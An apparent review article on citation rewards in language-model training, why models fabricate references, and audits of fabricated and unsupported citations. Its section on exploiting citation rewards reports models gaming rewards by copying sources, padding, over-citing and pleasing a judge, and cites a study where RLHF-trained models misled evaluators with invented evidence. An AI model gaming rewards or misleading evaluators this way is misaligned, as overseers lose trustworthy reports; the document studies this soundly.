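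In another test, they trained on one dataset at a time and used only some of the rewards to choose examples. Without the citation rewards, recall on ASQA was 50%, compared with 78% with all the rewards and 75% with imitation alone. A reward for correctness can therefore undo much of what a model has learned about citing. Without the correctness reward, citations on ASQA and ELI5 improved by a point or two, but the share of expected answers found on QAMPARI fell from 17% to 13%.

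Huang and colleagues then read 30 answers from their best model. Judging by the percentages they report, they found 19 citation errors. In 12 of these, the model had misread the passages it cited. In six it had cited irrelevant passages, and in one it had confused two passages' numbers. Automatic checkers tend to miss misreadings, so more training with the same reward might not remove them.

### Rewards that need no citation checker

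*SelfCite* (2025) takes its reward from the answering model's own probabilities. Suppose a model reads a long trial report, writes that magnesium tablets lowered blood pressure by 6 points, and cites two sentences. The software removes those two sentences from the report and checks whether the model now finds its statement less likely. Then it keeps only those two sentences and checks whether the statement stays likely. Adding the two changes in log probability gives

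reward = log P(statement | cited sentences only) − log P(statement | report without them)

The statement's probability given the full report appears in both changes with opposite signs, so it cancels out.

The method raised citation F1 by up to 5.3 points on LongBench-Cite, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues introduced with LongCite. A separate judge scores that benchmark, so inflation from a shared checker is less of a concern than it was with TRUE.

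This reward can still favour a mismatched citation. If the model misreads "2 points" as "6 points" whenever it sees the cited passage, the false statement is likely with the passage and unlikely without it, so the citation earns a high reward. A good citation can also earn too little reward. If the report gives its result in both the abstract and the main text, removing just one will barely change the statement's probability.

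*AttriCite* (2026) rewards a 4-billion-parameter model for recovering the paper that a human author cited. Published papers provide the correct answers, so no judge has to read the source. But an author's choice is only a rough proxy for whether a paper supports the sentence. Several papers may support it, and the model gets no credit for naming a different good one. Authors also cite papers for background or out of habit. Some of their citations don't support the sentence, but the reward still trains the model to reproduce them.

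### A citation reward in full

Deep research agents need a reward that can handle dozens of citations in one report. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) gives the complete formula for the one it uses. DR Tulu-8B, which first appeared in November 2025, is an 8-billion-parameter agent built on the open model Qwen3-8B. It searches the web and scientific papers, and every snippet it retrieves has an identifier. In its report, the model marks each sourced claim with a snippet's identifier, so an invented source is an identifier that matches nothing it retrieved.

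The citation reward works as follows:

1. Software splits the report into claims and lists the identifiers attached to each one.
2. If a claim has citations, a model judge reads all of its snippets together. It grades recall as 1, 0.5 or 0, as in LongCite, and precision as 1 if the snippets are relevant and 0 if they aren't.
3. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. Recall is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. Precision is 1 in both cases.
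4. The software calculates each claim's F1 from its two scores and averages this over all the claims.
5. It also calculates the share of the report's distinct identifiers that match a retrieved snippet.

citation reward = 0.6 × mean F1 + 0.4 × share of identifiers that match

If the mean F1 is 0.5 and 9 of 10 identifiers match, the reward is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. If all ten matched, it would be 0.70, so the invented identifier lowers the reward by only 0.04.

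That assumes F1 stays the same, as it might if the claim also cites a real snippet that supports it. If the invented identifier is the claim's only citation, the judge has nothing to read and should give the claim a recall of 0. In a report with ten claims, the model could lose up to another 0.06 this way. But a claim that needs a source and has none also gets a recall of 0, so a model that can't find a source loses only 0.04 by inventing one instead of leaving the claim uncited.

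A report also gets 0.4 toward its reward if every identifier matches a real snippet, even if none of the snippets supports the claim it is cited for.

Zhu and colleagues adapted the reward for DeepRubric-8B, another agent built on Qwen3-8B. They kept the weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but the second part of their formula also depends on the number of citations and how evenly they are spread through the report. Because the citation reward is a fifth of the total, one invented identifier among ten lowers the total by about 0.008, not counting any effect on F1. A separate reward for correct formatting adds 0.04 to the total if the report contains inline citations.

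Small penalties can still affect training, because both projects sample eight reports for each question and judge each one relative to the others. If the eight reports were otherwise equally good, a difference of 0.008 would decide which one the training favours. But reports usually differ in other ways. Half of DeepRubric's reward depends on how well a report meets a rubric, a list of criteria for its content, so a slightly more complete report can easily offset the penalty for an invented source.

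### What reinforcement learning added

Both agents cited much better after reinforcement learning. These are their scores on ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark of scientific questions that Hwang and colleagues studied:

| Model | Precision after imitation | Precision after RL | Recall after imitation | Recall after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 65.3 | 90.5 | 51.6 | 71.6 |
| DeepRubric-8B | 83.9 | 91.5 | 61.4 | 72.2 |

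With search tools but without this training, Qwen3-8B scored 53.7 on precision and 40.3 on recall. The benchmark's judge was not one of the models that gave the rewards, which makes these gains more convincing than those from TRUE.

Reinforcement learning improved DR Tulu's citations far more than imitation did, the reverse of what Huang and colleagues found. This is most likely because DR Tulu's imitation stage was weak. It used about 16,000 research sessions, most generated by GPT-5. Shao and colleagues removed sessions with formatting errors or wrong answers to short questions, but they didn't check whether the citations supported the claims. They also found that training on the full set slightly lowered citation scores.

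After imitating only 200 sessions written by GPT-5.1, DeepRubric-8B cited better than DR Tulu did after imitating 16,000. The teachers and questions differed, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. But the two models ended up within about a point of each other, which suggests that much of DR Tulu's 25-point gain in precision made up for a poor start.

Skipping imitation didn't work well either. When Shao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-8B, its average score on three benchmarks improved greatly but stayed below that of a model that had first imitated just 5% of the examples.

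They also tried a better-filtered form of imitation. The model wrote new reports, and for long questions they kept only those that scored above 0.6 on both citation precision and coverage of the rubric. Training the model to imitate these reports improved it slightly, but it then did worse under reinforcement learning than a model that had skipped this extra stage.

The citation reward was only one part of DR Tulu's training. Most of the reward came from rubrics. To see what the citation reward contributed, Shao and colleagues split the training at step 650 and continued it to step 1,300 both with and without that reward:

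| Training from step 650 to 1,300 | ScholarQA-CS2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| With citation reward | 86.4 | 60.6 |
| Without citation reward | 86.7 | 61.2 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that the rubrics produced most of the gains. The test is less clear for citations, because both versions had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps. It therefore can't show what would have happened if that reward had been absent from the start. The overall scores also combine citations with other qualities.

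The main training run suggests that the citation reward does matter over a longer period. Shao and colleagues turned it off at step 650 because it had stopped improving results and was slowing the training down. Each step produced 256 reports, so if each report had 30 cited claims and each claim needed two judgements, a step would require more than 15,000 judgements. They turned the reward back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped.

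In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, DR Tulu's citation recall fell from 76.1 at step 1,000 to 73.7 at step 1,900. The final model scored 71.6, even after the reward had been back on for 650 steps. Over the same period, its rubric score rose from 84.8 to 92.4. These are single evaluations, and differences of a point or so may be noise. Still, the scores suggest that as DR Tulu's reports covered more of what the rubrics required, a smaller share of their statements had full support.

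Reinforcement learning isn't the only way to get good citations. Ai2 ScholarQA runs an existing Claude Sonnet model through a fixed series of steps, collecting all its search results before it writes. It scored 92.4 on precision and 81.2 on recall in the same comparison. OpenAI's deep research system scored 77.4 and 43.1, but it supplied only links, so the judge had to use whole web pages instead of short snippets.

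### How models can exploit citation rewards

A model can raise its citation score without becoming more useful or more accurate, most easily by copying its sources. DeepRubric's instructions to its judge describe a fully supported claim as one where "statement and snippet parts are almost identical", which favours a copied sentence over an accurate summary. Huang and colleagues noticed that after training, their model's answers stayed closer to the wording of the passages. In DR Tulu's training, another model compares each group of reports and writes new rubrics, some of which penalise undesirable behaviour. Shao and colleagues say these can discourage, for example, word-for-word copying to boost citation precision.

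Partial credit lets a claim with a small factual error keep much of its score. DeepRubric's judge can rate a claim as partially supported even if a small part of it contradicts the snippet. Suppose the snippet cited for the earlier sentence about magnesium tablets confirms everything except the result. The claim could get a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1, giving it an F1 of 0.67 even though its main finding is wrong.

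Rubrics can catch some of these errors. Zhu and colleagues replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible false ones, then checked whether each original outscored its altered version. The original failed to do so in 46 pairs when the rubrics were built from retrieved evidence, and in 99 when a model wrote the rubrics from the question and the results of one search. A single wrong number would probably be harder to catch than several.

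Averaging scores over all claims, as ALCE does, encourages a model to make fewer, safer claims. Huang and colleagues added the scores up instead. With their weights, an extra sentence with one citation gains 0.4 if both the sentence and the citation pass, and loses 0.4 if both fail. This encourages longer answers, because adding a claim raises the expected score even if the claim is only slightly more likely to pass than fail.

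Padding can also raise an average. Under DR Tulu's formula, an uncited sentence that needs no source has an F1 of 1. Adding five such sentences to a report with ten claims and a mean F1 of 0.5 would raise the mean to 0.67. If every identifier matches, the citation reward would rise from 0.70 to 0.80, even though the citations are the same. This calculation is not evidence that DR Tulu pads its reports. The rubrics also discourage padding and omissions, because they reward specific content.

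A model can also exploit the reward by citing too much. DR Tulu's judge reads all of a claim's snippets together, so an irrelevant one isn't penalized if another is relevant. DeepRubric's formula gives extra credit for more citations, up to six different ones. One of DR Tulu's published reports, about a gene linked to migraine, recommends further laboratory experiments and attaches a citation to nearly every recommendation. It cites a page whose title gives a count of 90 disease-causing variants to support the need to study certain variants more closely. A list of variants seems an unlikely source for that advice, though the title alone doesn't prove a mismatch.

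A model may also learn the preferences of a particular judge. The version of DR Tulu trained without imitation earned a higher reward in training than the version trained with it, but did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to write in ways that GPT-4.1-mini, the training judge, scored highly but the benchmarks' judges didn't. They add that when all of a weak model's reports are poor, the judge may choose between them on superficial features.

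Replacing the model judge with people doesn't solve this problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training for human approval made models better at convincing evaluators who had limited time, but no better at the tasks. When answering questions about long texts, the models sometimes defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

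## Why do models invent references that do not exist?

The form of a reference is much easier for a language model to learn than its contents. References follow a few standard layouts that appear millions of times in the pretraining data. But a model has to learn each paper's authors and date separately, and these may appear only a few times. A model that can't recall the details can still produce plausible ones, and much of its later training gives it no reason to say "I don't know" instead.

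### Easy form, rare details

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek gave a title about algebraic methods, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one about learning and playing games, from MIT in 2007. All three sound like computer science dissertations, but every title and year is wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

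A model writes a reference one piece at a time. After it writes an author's name, hundreds of titles would suit the subject. The model gives the real title a clearly higher probability than the others only if the training text linked it to that author often enough. Otherwise the model picks one of the many plausible titles, then adds a journal, a year and page numbers to match. Each piece is a reasonable continuation of the ones before it, even if no such work exists.

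Fabricated references in published papers often look like these examples from *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), which examined papers from three major conferences on language technology. One paper cited a nonexistent article on AI for language learning, giving a real journal, a volume number and pages 1–15. The link opens a paper about something else. Another reference had an identifier that ends in 12345 and belongs to a different paper.

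In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that author names in fabricated references were 22% less likely than usual to match any real researcher. When a name did match, that researcher had on average 69% more publications than the authors in comparable real references. One would expect this if models fill gaps with the names that appeared most often in training.

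### Why good prediction leads to invention

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that pretraining alone can cause a model to invent facts, even if the training text contains no errors. The proof starts from calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it writes with a certain probability turn up about that often in ordinary text. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards accurate prediction.

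Suppose a body of training text mentions scholarly works 1,000 times, and 150 of those mentions are of works it mentions only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 15% of the mentions in new text of the same kind will be of works the training text never mentions. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

A calibrated model therefore has to give about 15% of its probability to works it has never seen. It can't tell which unseen titles are real, and for every real one there are vastly more plausible titles that nobody has written. Nearly all of that 15% goes to fabricated works. In Kalai and Vempala's simplest version, each training document states at most one fact, and the following holds with at least 99% probability:

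rate of invention ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when falsehoods far outnumber facts and the training text is large. The result also assumes that the unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

However, Kalai and Vempala doubt that this argument explains fabricated titles. Researchers publish to be noticed, so even an uncited paper tends to appear on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes. Few works apart from very recent ones would then appear only once in the training text, and the 15% in the example above would be far too high. They conclude that there is "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles" and suggest that the cause may be limited capacity, since a model's parameters must store much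 besides titles.

Their caveat applies to whether a work exists, but may not apply to what it found. A paper's title may appear on dozens of pages while a minor result appears only in the paper itself, so a model asked for the source of that result may have nothing to recall.

### When a model can't tell real from false

Kalai and colleagues later proved a more general result that also covers limited capacity. It relates writing references to the easier task of judging them. Applied to references, it imagines a test in which half the items are real and half are random plausible fakes. The model's own probabilities do the judging. If there are E possible fakes, an item counts as "real" when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Then

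rate of invention ≥ 2 × share of items misjudged − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid outputs and δ measures miscalibration. If the model misjudges 10% of the items, at least 20% of the references it writes will be fabricated, less two corrections that are normally small.

The proof adds up two kinds of mistake:

- **Fakes that look real.** Suppose a share a of the fakes gets a probability above 1/E. There are a × E of these, so together they make up more than a of what the model writes.
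- **Real references that look fake.** Suppose a share b of the references in real text gets a probability of 1/E or less. A calibrated model has to put about b of its own output in that low range too. The real references there can account for at most V/E of the output, so fakes fill nearly all the rest.

The total is at least a + b, minus the corrections. Each kind of item makes up half the test, so the share misjudged is (a + b)/2, which is where the 2 comes from. It doesn't matter why the model misjudges an item, for example because the work is rare or because the model is too small to store it.

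Both proofs apply to a model after pretraining, before any fine-tuning. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid inventing anything by answering from a fixed database and saying "I don't know" to all other questions, though it would be bad at predicting text. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a more pessimistic 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues as showing that no language model can be free of hallucinations on every possible input. This probably matters little for references, since software can look up whether a work exists.

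### Why later training doesn't remove it

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could in principle remove fabricated references that come from pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this by rewarding guesses. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing an answer correctly. Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers this way, with no credit for declining to answer, and the tenth gives partial credit.

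"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should decline. At 95%, it would gain half a point on average.

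Citation scores can also encourage guessing. ALCE's citation recall scores a bad citation no lower than a missing one, so a model trained on recall alone is not penalized for guessing.

Human raters' preferences may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models learn raters' preference for confident answers over hedged ones. A rater who doesn't look up references will probably prefer an answer with full bibliographic details to one stating that the model has none.

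The case against current grading is persuasive but indirect, because it relies on the arithmetic and the survey of benchmarks rather than a comparison of models trained under the two marking schemes. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that training on human preferences reduces some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions. Misconceptions may be easier to train away than fabricated references, because the same few recur, while every fabricated reference is different.

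### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning can also make invention more common. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question many times, using ten different prompts and collecting both its top answer and random samples. If it never gave the right answer, they labelled the fact unknown. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data while keeping the total amount of data fixed.

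The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all and had become worse at answering questions about other facts. Test accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for each 10% of the training set made up of unknown facts the model had learned, and rose by about 0.7 points for each 10% made up of known facts it had learned.

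The effect was largest when every training fact was unknown:

| Fine-tuned only on unknown facts | Stopped at the best point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| All test questions | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Questions the original model always got right | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The second row is striking because the model reliably knew these answers before fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues treat wrong answers as a sign of invention, which is reasonable here because the model had to answer from memory, without documents.

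Gekhman and colleagues didn't test references, but the same thing could easily happen with them. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on well-referenced essays without showing it the cited works. The model won't know many of the references, so it learns to write a specific reference whether or not it can recall one. GopherCite's training largely avoided this by always including the page that the approved answer quoted, so the model didn't have to recall anything. Its developers also stopped training after 60 steps, and stopping early is one of the two remedies that worked for Gekhman and colleagues. The other is to remove unknown facts from the training data, which for references would mean keeping only the ones the model can already produce.

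*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two follow-up findings. The first is that when a fine-tuned model is asked an unfamiliar question, its answer resembles the answers to unfamiliar questions in its training examples. If those answers had been "I don't know", the model would presumably give that answer too. The second is that names learned during fine-tuning become more likely even in unrelated contexts. The model could then list a newly learned author in references to papers outside that author's field.

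### Can a model detect its own inventions?

Models can, to some extent, identify references they have invented. Agrawal, Mackey and Kalai (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, had models produce references and then, without using a database or web search, questioned the same models about each one, for example by asking several times who wrote it. For real works, the models often gave the right authors. For fabricated ones, even GPT-4 often gave a different list each time.

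Asking a model several times who wrote a paper can reveal whether it invented the title, for the same reason that Gekhman and colleagues could identify unknown facts by repeated sampling. If the model learned the title and its authors in training, it gives the same names each time, but if it made the title up, many names are about equally plausible, so its answers vary.

The test will probably fail in some cases. If an invented title sounds like the work of one famous researcher, the model could name that person every time, making the reference look real. Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references do tend to credit prominent people. The model could also name different authors on each attempt for an obscure real paper, making it look fabricated.

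A model may write a reference that it would fail to confirm moments later, because ordinary text generation doesn't make it check first. Training could in principle teach a model to use its own confidence to check references, but some training makes that confidence less reliable. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but matched it less closely afterwards.

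### Training models to cite from memory

Another approach is to teach the model where each fact came from. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* tried this with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The researchers created 100,000 short documents of facts about imaginary people and gave each document an identifier built from the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They continued the model's pretraining on these documents, then fine-tuned it to answer questions and cite the right identifier. The fine-tuning questions covered half the documents, and the test questions came from the other half.

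Putting the identifier once at the start or end of a document didn't work well, apparently because the model linked it to the whole document and not to any single fact. Repeating it after every sentence worked best. The model then answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of source was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. It therefore got both the answer and the source right for about 42% of the questions.

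That result is modest, even though the conditions were easy. Each fact appeared in only one document, the sentences followed fixed templates, and the training data had to include shuffled copies of each document. Repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80% longer and left the model worse at predicting ordinary English. With random eight-digit identifiers, the 47.3% fell to 39.8%. Real references are also partly arbitrary, with volume and page numbers that don't follow from the content.

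TinyLlama couldn't fabricate a source because the software allowed only identifiers that existed. Any system with a complete list of valid sources could use the same restriction, but it doesn't help the model recall the right source. When TinyLlama couldn't recall it, it cited the wrong existing document instead of inventing one.

Quote-Tuning, also from 2024, uses preference optimisation to make a model favour answers that quote its pretraining text word for word. Software can then check whether a quoted passage occurs in that text. A match shows that someone wrote the words, but not that they are true. Later projects such as DR Tulu have trained models to cite documents they have just retrieved, so the models rely far less on memory.

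### How often models invent references

In a 2023 study, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues report that, in experiments from 2023 to 2025 that asked models for references, the fabrication rate ranged from 19.9% to 91.4% depending on the model, the field and the wording of the request.

Search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Here are five of the ten systems that Rao and colleagues tested on one set of research questions, where a broken link counts as fabricated if the Wayback Machine has no copy:

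| System | Links checked | Broken, no archived copy | Broken, but archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The last column may indicate where the links came from. A search index always contains some pages that have since gone offline, so a system that copies links from its search results should sometimes cite a page that is dead but archived. GPT-4o search preview and three other OpenAI models produced about 110 broken links in total, none of which were in the archive. Rao and colleagues say this is consistent with the models writing the links themselves instead of taking them from search results, though the researchers couldn't inspect the systems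 to confirm it.

They also suggest that agents may blend the patterns of several real web addresses into a new one. A model that types out a link can get it wrong even when the right page is in its context, just as it can get a title wrong. A system can prevent this by having the model output a short identifier, which ordinary software then replaces with the address.

Together, the two deep research agents fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight systems that used simple search. The agents' combined rate reflects Gemini more than deep research in general, because nearly three-quarters of their links came from Gemini. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5% of its links, which is below the average for simple search.

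Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but the rates may also be too high, because they count a real page as fabricated if it was never archived and has since disappeared. A reference can also give the wrong address for a real, correctly named article, so these rates can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, which concern whole references.

On a larger set of expert questions, 4.2% of links from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% from GPT-5.1 and 9.4% from Claude Sonnet 4.5 were broken. These figures include links to pages that once existed. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics but 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and in Onweller and colleagues' later tests, GPT-5.4 had no broken links.

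### Fabricated references in published papers

Fabricated references have spread into the research literature. Three audits have measured how far, but they counted different things.

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* of 2.47 million biomedical papers. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references they checked were fabricated, and all of them fitted the paper's narrow surgical topic. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports how the share of affected papers changed over time.

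Sakai and colleagues audited 17,842 papers from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences. Software flagged references it couldn't match to a database, and the researchers checked them by hand. They stopped checking a paper as soon as they found one fabricated reference, so their results show how many papers had at least one, but not the total number of fabricated references.

Zhao and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references from preprints on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and journal articles on PubMed Central, and measured how many couldn't be found. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the excess over the failure rate from before chatbots.

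| Audit | What it counts | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet* | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | about 4 (2023) | 56.9 (early 2026) |
| *The Lancet* | Papers with at least one | 1 in 2,828 (2023) | 1 in 277 (early 2026) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Papers with at least one | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Excess share of references with no match | baseline (before 2023) | 0.21% to 1.91%, by repository (August 2025) |

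Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four repositories gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. This figure is a statistical estimate, not a list of identified fakes. It is based on monthly numbers up to August and assumes that the trend continued to the end of the year.

The two audits that include PubMed Central differ about twentyfold. *The Lancet*'s figures imply about one fabricated reference in 7,700 by the end of 2025, while Zhao and colleagues estimate about one in 370. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) points out that the *Lancet* audit verified only references with a standard identifier, about 97 million out of 126 million. A fabricated work has no identifier of its own, so the audit could catch it only if the reference carried another work's identifier. *Practical Neurology* notes that the audit also didn't estimate how many fabricated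 references it missed. Its count is therefore probably much too low. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if authors have begun to cite more real sources that the databases don't cover, although they consider it conservative.

Most affected papers contain only a few fabricated references among many real ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the increase came mainly from papers in which at most a tenth of the references had no match. This suggests that the increase is due more to authors accepting references from a chatbot without checking each one than to a few people generating whole papers. Fabricated references were also more common in papers whose wording resembled AI-assisted writing. However, none of the audits can show that a model invented any particular reference, because paper mills, which sell fake research, also fabricate references, and authors can copy fabricated references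 from other papers.

The audits measure how many fabricated references people publish without checking, not how often models invent them. Suppose chatbots supply one in 1,000 published references and invent half of those, and nobody checks. Then 0.05% of published references are fabricated. If chatbots later supply one in 50 but invent only a tenth of those, the fabricated share rises to 0.2% even though the models have improved.

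Publication removes few of these references. Zhao and colleagues traced the journal versions of 2,241 preprints with unmatched references, and estimate that 85% of the fabricated references were still there. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks at ACL 2026 found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers.

Some fabricated works now have their own entries in Google Scholar because several papers cite them. Future models will train on those papers. If a fabricated reference appears often enough in the training text, a model could recall it as consistently as a real one, which would defeat tests like that of Agrawal and colleagues.

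## Why do real sources often fail to support the claims that cite them?

A system that searches the web usually has real pages on the right topic in its context, so it seldom invents a source. Its citations fail more often because the cited page doesn't support the sentence that cites it. The sentence may include a detail from a different page, overstate a finding, or repeat a summary that was already wrong.

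### Working links, unsupported claims

The table shows the results for each of the 14 models that Onweller and colleagues tested with web search. The first column gives the share of questions for which the model produced a report with valid citations. The other columns give the share of citations that passed each check.

| Model | Cited report produced | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
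|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
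| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The commercial models differ by only 6 points on whether their links work, but by 38 points on whether the cited sources support the claims. Newer versions weren't consistently better on support. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 below GPT-5.2, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 above Sonnet 4.5.

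The paper describes a set of 130 questions, but this table probably covers only 30. Every figure in the first column is a multiple of one-thirtieth, and some, such as 83.3%, are impossible with 130 questions. If the table does cover only 30, Pixtral Large's scores come from five reports.

Onweller and colleagues also noticed that OpenAI's models cited the most, but Anthropic's had the best-supported citations. GPT-5 Mini produced 1,272 cited passages and had the lowest support score of any commercial model. The researchers suggest that a model drawing on more passages is more likely to mix them up. But the companies' models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence.

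### More searching, less support

To test the idea more directly, Onweller and colleagues limited how many times two models could use their tools while researching a report. This is the share of citations that supported the facts at each limit:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
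| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper's abstract reports the average of these two drops as "approximately 42%", though it is 42 percentage points. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout, so the models kept finding suitable pages but described them less accurately.

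The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in the main test, where the commercial models made at least 73 tool calls, but only 35% to 37% at similar limits here. This gap suggests that the questions differed or the samples were small.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall in the share of supported claims to information overload. The share may instead have fallen because a model with only two searches writes a short report of basic facts, which are easy to support, while a model with 150 searches tries to include finer details. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't hold the content of the reports fixed. The number of supported claims may also have risen even as their share fell.

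Extra citations also brought no benefit in the link checks by Rao and colleagues. GPT-5.1 gave about 46 links per question, compared with 11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its rate of broken links was about twice as high.

### Why benchmark scores can't be compared directly

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported much higher scores. The benchmark has 100 research tasks written by specialists, half in Chinese and half in English. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lists each statement with its link, removes duplicates, and decides whether the linked page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of supported statements in each report, averaged over the tasks. On a sample of 100 statements, the judge agreed with 96% of people's "support" verdicts and 92% of their "not support" verdicts.

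*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, has 100 tasks adapted from its users' requests. For each task, experts wrote a list of about 39 criteria with the help of a language model. About five of these concern citations, mainly whether the report cites suitable primary documents. A report earns points for meeting desirable criteria and loses points for faults:

score = points earned / maximum possible points

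The software raises any negative score to zero.

| System | Citation accuracy, Du and colleagues | Supported citations per report, Du and colleagues | Citation quality, *DRACO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 | 64.6% |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 | – |
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 | 51.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 | 45.8% |

OpenAI's system scored 78% on Du and colleagues' benchmark, which measures how many of the citations in a report hold up. It scored 46% on *DRACO*, but this doesn't mean that its citations got worse, because a report can lose points there for leaving out an important primary source even if every citation it contains is accurate.

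The systems also changed between the two tests. Du and colleagues collected their reports in April and May 2025. The Perplexity system in the last column ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which didn't exist then. *DRBench Pro* (2026) warns that any comparison across benchmarks has to account for differences in settings, model versions and metric definitions.

Scores depend on the formula too. Perplexity's researchers also calculated the share of citation criteria that each system passed, ignoring the criteria's weights. OpenAI's system scored 60.4% by that measure, nearly 15 points higher than its weighted score for the same reports.

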